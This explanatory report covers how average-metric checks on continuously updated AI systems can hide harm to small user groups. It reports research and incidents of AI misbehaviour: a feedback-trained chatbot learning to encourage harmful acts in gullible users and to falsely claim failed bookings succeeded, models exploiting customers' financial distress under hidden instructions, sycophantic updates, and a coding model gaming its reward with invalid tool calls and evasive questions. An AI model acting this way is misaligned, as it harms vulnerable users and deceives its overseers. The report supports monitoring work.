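# Detecting harm to subgroups behind average gains in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

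## How an average can improve while a group gets worse

A continuously optimised system is a deployed AI system that its operator repeatedly updates using data from its users. Some coding assistants, recommendation feeds and ride-hailing dispatchers work this way. The older approach was to train a model, freeze it, release it, and retrain it only when its results got worse. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this "train-then-fix" and argues against it wherever the operator can still score the system's behaviour after release, because conditions keep changing. Demand shifts with the seasons, operators change their goals, users make requests that no training set contained, and the system's own outputs affect what happens next. When Lyft began using a self-updating algorithm to match riders to drivers in 2021, every match moved a driver and so changed which matches were possible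 afterwards.

The operator updates the model in a loop. It serves one version of the model, called a checkpoint, and observes whether users keep a suggestion, rephrase a question, press thumbs-down or leave. It converts these observations into a score, and a training step adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The operator then checks the new checkpoint against the old one. If the check goes well, it serves the new one, whose users supply the data for the next round. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the loop takes about five hours at the coding company Cursor. Other operators take weeks or months.

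Checks on an update can miss a loss to a small group because they usually rely on aggregate metrics, which average over all users or all interactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested ChatGPT updates on a small number of users before release, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. An update in April 2025 did well on these aggregate measures, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter users and to endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. The company gave no breakdown by type of user, so its account does not show whether the harm fell on a minority.

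### What an A/B test measures

The standard check is an A/B test. The operator randomly splits users into two arms, one that keeps the old checkpoint and one that receives the new one. The arms then contain nearly the same mix of people, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the update. This difference, the treatment effect, is how much an outcome changes because people received the new version instead of the old. It has an average over all users and a value within each slice, which is a subset of users, inputs or conversations that the operator measures separately. A slice made up of people can also be called a group. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year.

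Two arms will differ a little even if both receive the same checkpoint. Statisticians therefore divide the observed difference by its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce, and call the result z. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the update has no effect. By convention, a difference is "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below -1.96. About 5% of updates that do nothing will therefore produce a false alarm.

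The chance that a statistically significant improvement is false depends on how many updates work in the first place, and it can be well above 5%. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) explains why, and finds the mistake of assuming 5% in vendors' documentation and in textbooks. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 updates are real improvements, roughly the median success rate at companies that have published one, and that the tests catch 80 of them. Of the 900 updates that do nothing, 2.5%, or about 22, will look like significant improvements by luck. About 22 of the 102 apparent successes, or 22%, are therefore false.

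The figure of 80 caught out of 100 is the power of the test: the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. For a monitor, meaning the person or team who watches the system for harm, the effect in question is a harm, and low power means missed harm. Power depends on how many users each arm has. A common rule of thumb for 80% power is

users per arm ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

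where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much it differs from user to user. For a success rate p the variance is p(1 − p), and *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the formula in that form. Because δ enters as a square, halving the difference one wants to detect quadruples the number of users. A slice that shows no significant harm may simply be a slice with too few people in it.

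### The arithmetic

An average over all users equals the average within each group, weighted by that group's share of users. Subtract the old average from the new one, keep the shares fixed, and the result is

overall change = sum over groups of (share of users × change in that group)

A term in this sum can be negative. For example, a hypothetical assistant completes 80% of its users' tasks. An update raises the rate to 81% for 98% of users and lowers it to 60% for the other 2%, who share a trait.

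| Group | Share of users | Old success | New success | Change (points) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 98% | 80% | 81% | +1 | +0.98 |
| Harmed slice | 2% | 80% | 60% | −20 | −0.40 |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 80.58% | +0.58 | +0.58 |

The average rises by 0.58 points. A gain of one point for 98% of users outweighs any loss of less than 49 points for the remaining 2%, so that smaller group's success rate could have fallen almost to 31% before the average stopped improving.

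Suppose the operator now runs an A/B test with 50,000 users per arm. The standard error of the overall difference is about 0.25 points, so z is about 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.02. By the usual convention, the update is a success. The gain is 0.7% in relative terms, which is an ordinary size, since Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues note that improvements in such tests are typically under one percent. The harmed slice has 1,000 users in each arm. Its success rate has fallen by 20 points with a standard error of about 2, which gives a z of about 10, a result that chance would almost never produce.

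So the evidence of harm is far stronger than the evidence of benefit. By the sample-size formula, about 80 users per arm would be enough to detect a 20-point fall with 80% power, and the operator has more than ten times that number. Detecting a one-point fall in the same group would take about 26,000 users per arm, so a small group can suffer mild harm that no test of this size will reliably find. The evidence of the large harm was in the logs from the start, but nobody had computed the success rate for those 2,000 people.

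Choosing which slices of users to check is difficult, because a slice reveals the harm only if the harmed users are concentrated in it. Suppose the monitor breaks the results down by country, and the harmed users are spread evenly across 20 equally large countries. Every country then shows the same gain of 0.58 points, with a z of about 0.5, and no alarm goes off. Suppose instead that the monitor breaks the results down by device type, and all the harmed users own one type that accounts for 10% of users. Success on that device falls by 3.2 points, with a z of about 4, although four in five of its owners are better off. A slice can therefore work without matching the harmed group exactly. But checking more and finer slices produces more false alarms. A monitor who tests 1,000 unaffected slices at the usual threshold should expect around 50.

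### Evidence from real systems

In *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues at LinkedIn give the example of ten people who each visit a website once a day. A change that doubles total visits may double everyone's, or it may more than quadruple some people's and reduce the rest. A platform that reports only averages will show the same result for both. The researchers measured how unequally engagement was distributed in each arm of thousands of LinkedIn experiments run over a year. They report that changes with no detectable average effect often shifted the distribution, but they don't give a rate. In one case, a team promoted a feature, saw no average harm to the rest of the site, found that inequality of engagement had risen, and eventually cancelled the change. Rising inequality is an imperfect sign of harm, because it can come from gains that some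 people merely missed. If the true average effect is zero, though, any gains must be offset by losses to other people, which is why *What's the Harm?* (2022) rejects the word "harmless" for such changes.

*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and a scheduled halfway check at which investigators could stop it for harm. The treatment had no effect on 90% of participants and harmed the other 10%. Even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome, a standard stopping test on the pooled data halted the trial less than 20% of the time.

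They also examined a real A/B test of a software update with 500,000 participants. A measure of bad user experience rose sharply in one of eight regions, rose slightly in three, did not change significantly in two and fell in two. The pooled test detected the problem after 60,000 participants, while a test confined to the worst-hit region would have needed data from 40,000. Uneven harm can therefore show up in the average, but it may take longer to do so, and more people experience it in the meantime.

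For language models, there is evidence at the level of individual questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small open-weight models and counted "negative flips", which are items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. On a set of 164 programming problems, each of five updates within a model family produced between 10 and 17 negative flips. These flips amount to harm to a group only if the same kind of user keeps supplying the items that flip, and a benchmark can't show whether that happens because it has no users.

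### Masking and what resembles it

The invented assistant is an example of masking, in which larger or more numerous gains elsewhere hide a real loss in one slice. The reported average is correct, but the monitor has to check whether the update made any slice worse, by keeping the random split and computing the treatment effect for each slice.

Simpson's paradox is a different problem, although people often use the name for any disagreement between a total and its parts. It is a comparison whose direction in every slice reverses when someone pools the slices, because different mixes of cases used the two versions. The identity above assumed a fixed mix. If the shares move as well, the overall change gains a second part:

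sum over groups of (new share − old share) × new success rate

This part can be large even if no group's experience has changed. Suppose an operator compares this month's results from the new checkpoint with last month's from the old one, after many newcomers with easy requests have arrived. The overall average can rise even if results get worse for every group. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains, such a reversal requires a link between which group people belong to and which version they receive, and random assignment in a large sample approximately removes that link. The monitor therefore needs to check whether the same mix of people used both versions. If not, the comparison needs correcting before anyone interprets it, whereas masking can occur even in a flawless experiment.

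Sometimes the records contain no attribute that would let the monitor separate out the harmed group. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues gave the name hidden stratification to meaningful subsets that the labels do not distinguish and on which a model may perform differently. In medicine, the rare, unlabelled subset can be the dangerous one. Larger subsets dominate the overall score, so a model can have an excellent score and still fail on the rare subset. Hidden stratification is a gap in the records and can exist without any update to the model. The monitor's problem is hardest when hidden stratification coincides with masking, so that the 2% have lost 20 points and no recorded attribute identifies them. The question is then which differences between users the records fail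 to capture.

Finally, a group may have had poor service all along. If the 2% had a success rate of 60% both before and after the update, they contribute nothing to the sum, and every comparison of checkpoints will correctly show no decline for as long as the system runs. To find them, the monitor has to compare their current success rate with that of other groups or with some minimum, rather than with their own past rate. Restoring the old checkpoint helps people whose success rate fell from 80% to 60% but not people who were already at 60%, and a snapshot of the new checkpoint's success rates can't distinguish the two groups.

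### The order of the work

These differences largely determine the order in which a monitor works. The monitor first needs a sound comparison, because an uneven mix of users can create false changes or hide real ones. It then chooses slices and a harm metric for them, which measures damage to users separately from the score the system is learning to raise. It should make these choices before seeing results, because anyone who picks slices afterwards can find one that looks bad. Next, it tests the chosen slices, allowing for how many there are and how often new checkpoints arrive, and searches for harmed slices that nobody listed. The search picks out extremes, including some that arise by chance, so its findings need confirmation on fresh data. The last step is deciding what to do, which requires more than statistics. Adam and colleagues set out the main options for a harmful experiment: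 stop it for everyone when the harm is grave, stop it only for the harmed group when the harm is milder, or continue when the harm is trivial compared with the benefit.

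## How learning from user feedback can harm a minority

An update made the hypothetical assistant worse for 2% of its users, and the arithmetic would be the same whatever the cause. In a continuously optimised system, the learning itself can cause such harm in at least two ways. A badly served group may start to leave, so it supplies less data for the next update and gets even worse service. Or the model may learn to identify users who reward harmful behaviour and behave that way only with them. The averages no longer include users who have left, but they do include those who reward harmful behaviour, whose feedback pushes the averages up.

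### A badly served group leaves

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Some speakers with those accents get discouraged and stop using it. The operator retrains the recogniser on data from the people who remain, fewer of whom have the accent, and the next version may serve those speakers even worse. The researchers turned this story into a model that runs in rounds. For each group,

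users next round = users this round × share who stay + newcomers

As a group's error rate rises, a smaller share of its users stay. In each round, the operator fits a new version of the model that minimises the average error over all current users, without knowing which group each user belongs to.

In the simplest case, the share of users who leave each round equals the error rate, so a group that gets wrong answers 20% of the time loses 20% of its members each round. If the error rate stays constant, a group's size settles where departures equal arrivals, which is the number of newcomers per round divided by the error rate. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group with a 1% error rate settles at 100,000 users and a group with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The badly served group ends up as about 2% of the user base even though both groups attract the same number of newcomers. An operator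 could easily mistake its small size for a lack of interest.

Learning from feedback can harm a group even when the groups start out equal. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, each group is a cloud of points on a plane, and the system sorts the points into two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. Each group starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 a round. At first accuracy is high for both groups, so an audit at launch would have found the system fair. Then, by chance, the system makes slightly more errors on one group, slightly more of that group's members leave, and the next line shifts to favour the other group. In most runs, accuracy for the shrinking group fell quickly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 almost none of its members were left in the data.

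Whether a small imbalance grows depends partly on how far the groups' needs conflict. Suppose one group wants a setting at −1 and another wants it at +1, the system chooses the average of its users' preferences, and people leave more often the further the setting is from their own preference. With equal groups, the setting is 0 and everyone is equally dissatisfied. If one group becomes slightly larger, the setting moves towards its preference and members of the smaller group leave more often. Equal numbers of newcomers join each group, which pulls the groups back towards balance, but under the leaving rule the researchers chose, this pull is too weak and a small imbalance grows by about 10% a round. If one setting could satisfy everybody, this feedback would not start.

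Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average error under the least favourable reweighting of users, rather than the average over users as they are. The smallest group worth protecting sets the limit on the reweighting. In practice, the training ignores every example whose error score is below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. The operator needs no group labels, because a badly served group will show up among the examples with large errors. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the minority, and at about 75% for a group that made up only 1% of users.

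The researchers also tested the method with people, using autocomplete systems trained on tweets in varying mixtures of African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used 1,000 workers' answers to simulate how the two user populations would change. Training for the worst-off users raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but made results slightly worse for the majority. No one actually left a product, however, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed.

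Some evidence from a real product suggests that dissatisfied users leave. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among users of Meta's AI assistant, a thumbs-down ratio ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation across all users. The evidence for the rest of the spiral, in which a particular group shrinks and the retrained model gets worse for it, comes from simulations.

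The remedy has limits, several of which Hashimoto and colleagues point out. It can protect members of a well-served group who happen to have large errors instead of a real minority, and bad data from an attacker can look like data from a neglected group. They consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. It also identifies neglected users by their large errors, so it can't help people who are harmed while their measured errors are small. For example, if the training signal is a thumbs-up, a user who approves of harmful advice counts as one of the best served.

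### Training finds the users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied users they call "gameable", whose approval a chatbot can win through harmful behaviour. An example is someone with a gambling problem who gives higher ratings to a chatbot that encourages the next bet.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to make the approved replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The updated chatbot held the next batch of conversations, as it would in a system that keeps learning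 after deployment, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, all the simulated users were gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told customers that the booking had gone through. Customers could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to do any of this. A chatbot's replies vary at random, and when a slightly more indulgent one earned a better rating, training produced more like it.

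Users would not realistically all reward bad advice, so the researchers next mixed gameable and ordinary users in therapy-style conversations. Each conversation opened with a profile like those a chatbot's memory feature might store, listing the user's age, job, problem and character traits. The gameable users' traits suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others' suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign of the effect fading at smaller percentages.

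In the simulation with two clouds of points, the groups had to share a single line, but a chatbot can treat each user differently, so 98% of users can't outvote the other 2%. Encouraging a gambler earns a high rating from a gameable user and a low one from an independent user, so the chatbot gets the highest overall score by telling them apart. Training on extreme ratings may also give a small group extra influence. If the gameable 2% gave the highest ratings, they would supply about a third of the conversations in the top sixteenth.

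The harmed users may have no obvious trait in common. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the researchers removed the traits that revealed which ones. In one version, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target people who like red, and it did so faster than with the gullible profiles, perhaps because a word like "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to judge from the conversation itself. It then made more mistakes, and was harmful in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Nobody monitoring the system would think to track people who like red as a subgroup, and when the only clue is how someone talks, no stored attribute identifies the group.

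Standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Training often had no effect on the scores even when every user was gameable, and when only 2% were, the trained model scored the same as the original. This is probably because benchmark questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Detecting it requires examining the model's replies to conversations like those it trained on, which usually only the operator has.

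Two precautions did not solve the problem either. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harm in the therapy conversations did not fall much, but the benchmark scores improved, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before they could count as good examples. This often helped, though none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to talk customers out of booking, for instance by questioning whether the trip was a good idea. Customers would have discovered the lies sooner or later, but they probably wouldn't notice that the chatbot had steered them away from booking.

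All of the experiments used simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had written. The booking tool always failed, the profiles in the main experiment explicitly stated the weakness, and a small language model mostly replaced human judgement. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training on feedback can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does. Their relevance to products depends on whether at least a few real users reward harmful replies.

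The models were also small. The researchers saw harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models too, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models but did not train them on feedback, so their study is not a replication. They gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer a customer towards an option the model would not otherwise recommend, such as a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. The customer's message contained either a sign of vulnerability, for example that money was extremely tight, or a matching sentence that stated the opposite.

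Fourteen of the models followed the instruction, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money trouble to do so. Across the nine open-weight models, the instruction increased such exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers mentioned money trouble than when they sent the matching sentence. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who admitted to knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever pushed the hidden option. Most of these models could therefore recognise a weakness and use it without any special training. It is still unknown whether training on user feedback would lead models to use this ability.

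### What companies have observed

Feedback training can harm a minority of a product's users in this way only if harmful conversations get better ratings than others, training on the ratings changes the model, and the change mainly affects the people who rated the harmful conversations highly. There is evidence from products for the first two conditions, but hardly any for the third.

The evidence on ratings comes from Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or make personal decisions for them. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as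 none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for some 40% of all traffic. The rate also rose with signs that the user was vulnerable. At 100 million conversations a day, the most common kind of severe case would appear in 76,000 of them. Yet if an update doubled how often it appeared, the thumbs-up rate over all conversations could move by at most 0.076 percentage points.

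User approval might even be higher in conversations that risk harming the user. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, probably because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret. Users seem to have approved of some harmful conversations without noticing the harm, and to have given lower ratings when they did notice it.

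Users chose whether to give these ratings, which apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the cases are spread across many people or concentrated among a few. Users' ratings also don't always directly shape a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a model that scores replies, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 candidate replies hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. An operator who trained directly on thumbs-up ratings would have no such preference model to limit their effect.

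Han and colleagues at Meta tested what happens when user approval becomes part of an assistant's training target. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, or "love" reaction, and used its predictions as one reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the assistant. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, a small weight on them raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% relative gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one, and the safety score fell in both versions.

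The model also learned to raise its score by saying goodbye, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

In Meta's breakdown by type of use, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Relationships were also the area where Claude's conversations had the most disempowerment potential. These findings don't establish a link between hearts and harm, because Meta's breakdown doesn't cover harm and the studies concern different assistants.

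In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a ChatGPT update that was also trained on user approval. The update, to the model GPT-4o, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update generally did well on the company's prepared tests, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The A/B test was favourable, and the only warning came from expert testers who were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it anyway, but has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

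In this incident, aggregate metrics missed a harm, but the incident doesn't provide a measurement of harm to a subgroup. The flattery may have affected some users more than others, because ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI had no evidence that this effect was broad. The chatbot in the main simulation also used stored profiles to recognise gameable users.

Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback or engagement. They think such training could have contributed, but have no evidence that it did. Simulations make it plausible that a deployed system has learned to single out vulnerable users, but no one has observed this.

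### Whether real users expose the problem

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from real users. They report that in A/B tests of Composer, Cursor's coding model, its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These figures are averages, with no breakdown by type of user. Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways Composer gamed its reward.

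Cursor's coding model, Composer, calls tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

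The argument for optimism is that real users make it harder for a model to game its reward undetected. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the score reveals the cheating. People who need working code will object, so each attempt at gaming becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues say this holds only if the reward captures what users want.

That condition is hard to meet because users have to notice the failure, care about it and react in a way that the operator records. Even in the case of the clarifying questions, Cursor says its own monitoring caught the problem. The simulated customers with failed bookings could not see what had gone wrong. Many of the Claude users whose false beliefs grew stronger gave a thumbs-up. People who give up on a product may send one bad signal and then nothing. When only 2% of users object, better feedback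 from everyone else can still raise the average and hide their objections.

Coding assistants can cause this harm too, because code that works can still be insecure. Suppose a beginner keeps an edit without noticing that it contains a security flaw. Cursor would count the edit as a success, and if beginners keep flawed edits more often than experts do, training can teach the model to offer beginners more of them. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may not be found for months. With a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, the operator could release more than thirty versions a week during that delay, each trained on data that counts such edits as good.

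## Comparing versions without being misled by who is counted

Operators often run several checkpoints at once and let optimisation software choose which one handles each request. If the software sends the checkpoints different mixes of requests, comparing their overall results can produce Simpson's paradox, where one checkpoint does better overall but worse on every type of request.

Suppose an assistant receives 2,000 tasks, half of them easy and half hard. The old checkpoint completes 90% of the easy tasks it gets and 50% of the hard ones, while the new checkpoint completes 88% and 45%. The new checkpoint is cheaper to run, so the optimiser sends it 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones.

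| Tasks | New: received | New: completed | Old: received | Old: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 792 (88%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 100 | 45 (45%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 837 (83.7%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

If each checkpoint had handled all 2,000 tasks, the old one would have completed 70% and the new one 66.5%. The pooled figures instead put the new checkpoint ahead by almost 30 points. An operator who trusted them would retire the better version, and people with hard tasks would lose the most.

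### Traffic shares that change

The paradox can appear even if each version serves a random sample of users every day. Operators usually release an update to a few users first and then to more, to limit the damage if the update is bad. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) warned in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that this gradual release makes it easy to choose the worse version.

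Slides from Microsoft (2009) give a simplified example of a website with a million users a day. On Friday, 1% of users get the new version, and 2.30% of them convert (for example, by buying something), against 2.02% of the rest. On Saturday, the users are split evenly. Both versions have lower conversion rates that day, but the new one still leads by 1.20% to 1.00%. Over the two days combined, however, the new version trails by 1.22% to 1.68%, because 98% of its users came on Saturday, when conversion was low, compared with about a third of the old version's users. For an operator who releases a checkpoint every few hours, the time of day can distort the comparison in the same way.

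Some optimisers, such as bandit algorithms, continually change how traffic is divided, sending more to whichever option has done best so far. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing experiment at Amazon in which a bandit was sending most traffic to message A after the eighth day. Response rates were also changing over time, so the running averages and the day-by-day comparisons favoured different messages. By the fourteenth day, when the experimenter had to choose, message B had received so little traffic that the test had lost much of its statistical power.

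### Versions that reach different people

Random assignment does not guarantee a fair comparison if a later step decides which of the assigned people see the thing being tested. The best-documented case is advertising. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) describes a Facebook test of 14 ads, most of them recruiting for jobs with the City of Detroit. Facebook randomly decided which ad each person could see, but its targeting algorithm then decided who saw one. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. When a platform shows each ad to a different mix of people, this is called divergent delivery.

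The Detroit test did not show a reversal, but Braun and Schwartz constructed an example of one. An ad about words raises the response by 12 among "Poets" and 31 among "Quants", while an ad about numbers raises it by 8 and 29. The words ad has the larger effect in both groups. However, the platform shows the words ad to an audience that is 42% Quants and the numbers ad to one that is 74% Quants, so the reported effects are 20 for words and 24 for numbers. The advertiser can't see the two groups that would explain this result.

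Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common such imbalance is. They compared audiences on traits such as age and on the 72 numbers in each user's embedding, which Meta's models use to represent that person. Across 181,890 A/B tests of competing ads, 22% of the differences between audiences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests that withheld an ad from a random control group, only 0.16% were that large, because both groups had gone through the same targeting.

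Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in 20 A/B tests whose ads had identical settings, including where the ads could appear, or in another test they set up themselves. The sample is small, and four of the five researchers work for Meta. They don't claim that identical settings always remove the imbalance.

The operator of an assistant usually controls which checkpoint each user gets, but a metric can still count different things in each arm. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN home page in which links opened in a new tab. The page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although the change should not have slowed it. With the old design, people returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. When links opened in a new tab, the home page stayed open, so there were 7.8% fewer page loads.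 The missing loads were mostly fast, which raised the average.

In another MSN test, the designers moved a block of links higher up the page. Clicks rose by 74%, but displays rose by 200%, so the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the numerator and denominator of every ratio alongside the ratio.

The share of Composer's edits that users keep could mislead in the same way. When Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, the edits it still made were presumably safer on average, so the share kept could have risen even if its code did not improve.

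### Correcting an uneven mix

The most reliable remedy is to assign users at random and keep each version's share constant throughout the comparison. But the optimiser then can't send each task to the version predicted to do best, and the operator can't raise a new version's share gradually. A compromise is to randomise a small part of the traffic, such as 5%, and compare versions only there, though this gives the comparison less statistical power. If the shares change from day to day but assignment is random within each day, the monitor can compare the versions day by day and average the differences.

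If the shares were uneven and the slices are known, the monitor can reweight the results to a fixed mix:

adjusted success = sum over slices of (fixed share of the slice × the version's success in that slice)

With half the weight on easy tasks and half on hard ones, the new checkpoint in the first example scores 66.5% and the old one 70%. But the new checkpoint's hard-task score comes from only 100 tasks. The adjusted difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so it could easily be chance. An even random split of the same tasks would have reduced the standard error to about 1.9, so the uneven split needs about 2.7 times as many tasks for the same precision.

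Reweighting also can't account for a slice until it has data. If versions perform differently on weekdays and weekends, more traffic on Friday can't show which is better over a whole week. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) calls such delays unavoidable and finds that algorithms that ignore the variation can go wrong.

A larger problem is that the records may lack the trait that made the mix uneven. Braun and Schwartz could see the gender of each ad's audience, but they argue that reweighting by gender wouldn't have fixed the comparison, because the targeting depended mostly on information that Facebook didn't share.

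An operator who runs the optimiser has a way round this. The optimiser can record, for every task, the probability with which it chose each version. Inverse-probability weighting then gives more weight to the tasks a version was unlikely to receive:

estimated success = (1 / N) × sum over tasks the version handled of (outcome / probability of sending that task to this version)

Here N is the number of tasks handled by all versions together, and the outcome is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one. In the example, each easy task that the new checkpoint completed counts as 1/0.9 and each hard one as 1/0.1. The sum is 792/0.9 + 45/0.1 = 1,330, and dividing it by 2,000 gives 66.5%, the same answer as before. The calculation doesn't require knowing which tasks were hard. To get a figure for one group of users, the monitor applies the formula to that group's tasks alone.

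Weighting makes the estimates noisier. A task that had a 1% chance of going to a version counts a hundred times if it goes there, so a few odd results can swing the estimate. If the optimiser never sends some kind of task to a version, weighting can't be used to estimate how that version would have handled it. Operators can avoid both problems by giving every version a minimum chance of receiving every task, but this means knowingly sending some tasks to a version that is probably worse for them.

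Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021) tested both corrections in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. People mostly rate items that an earlier recommender showed them, so a new model can score well by favouring the same items. In ratings from Yahoo's music service, one model beat another 0.270 to 0.266 on a standard measure of ranking quality. Without five very popular songs, which supplied 8% of the ratings, it lost 0.218 to 0.250. It also lost, 0.169 to 0.172, on ratings of randomly chosen songs, which no recommender had influenced. The five overexposed songs decided the overall result, though this isn't strictly Simpson's paradox because the model did win on those songs.

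Jadidinejad and colleagues then ranked 104 models by each method and compared each ranking with the one from randomly chosen songs. They used a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 for the uncorrected scores, 0.64 for inverse-probability weighting and 0.71 for reweighting by popularity. On a smaller dataset about coats, the figures were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.28. The gains from inverse-probability weighting were not statistically significant, but the probabilities had to be estimated from each item's popularity, so an operator with exact records might do better.

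### Counting the people who left

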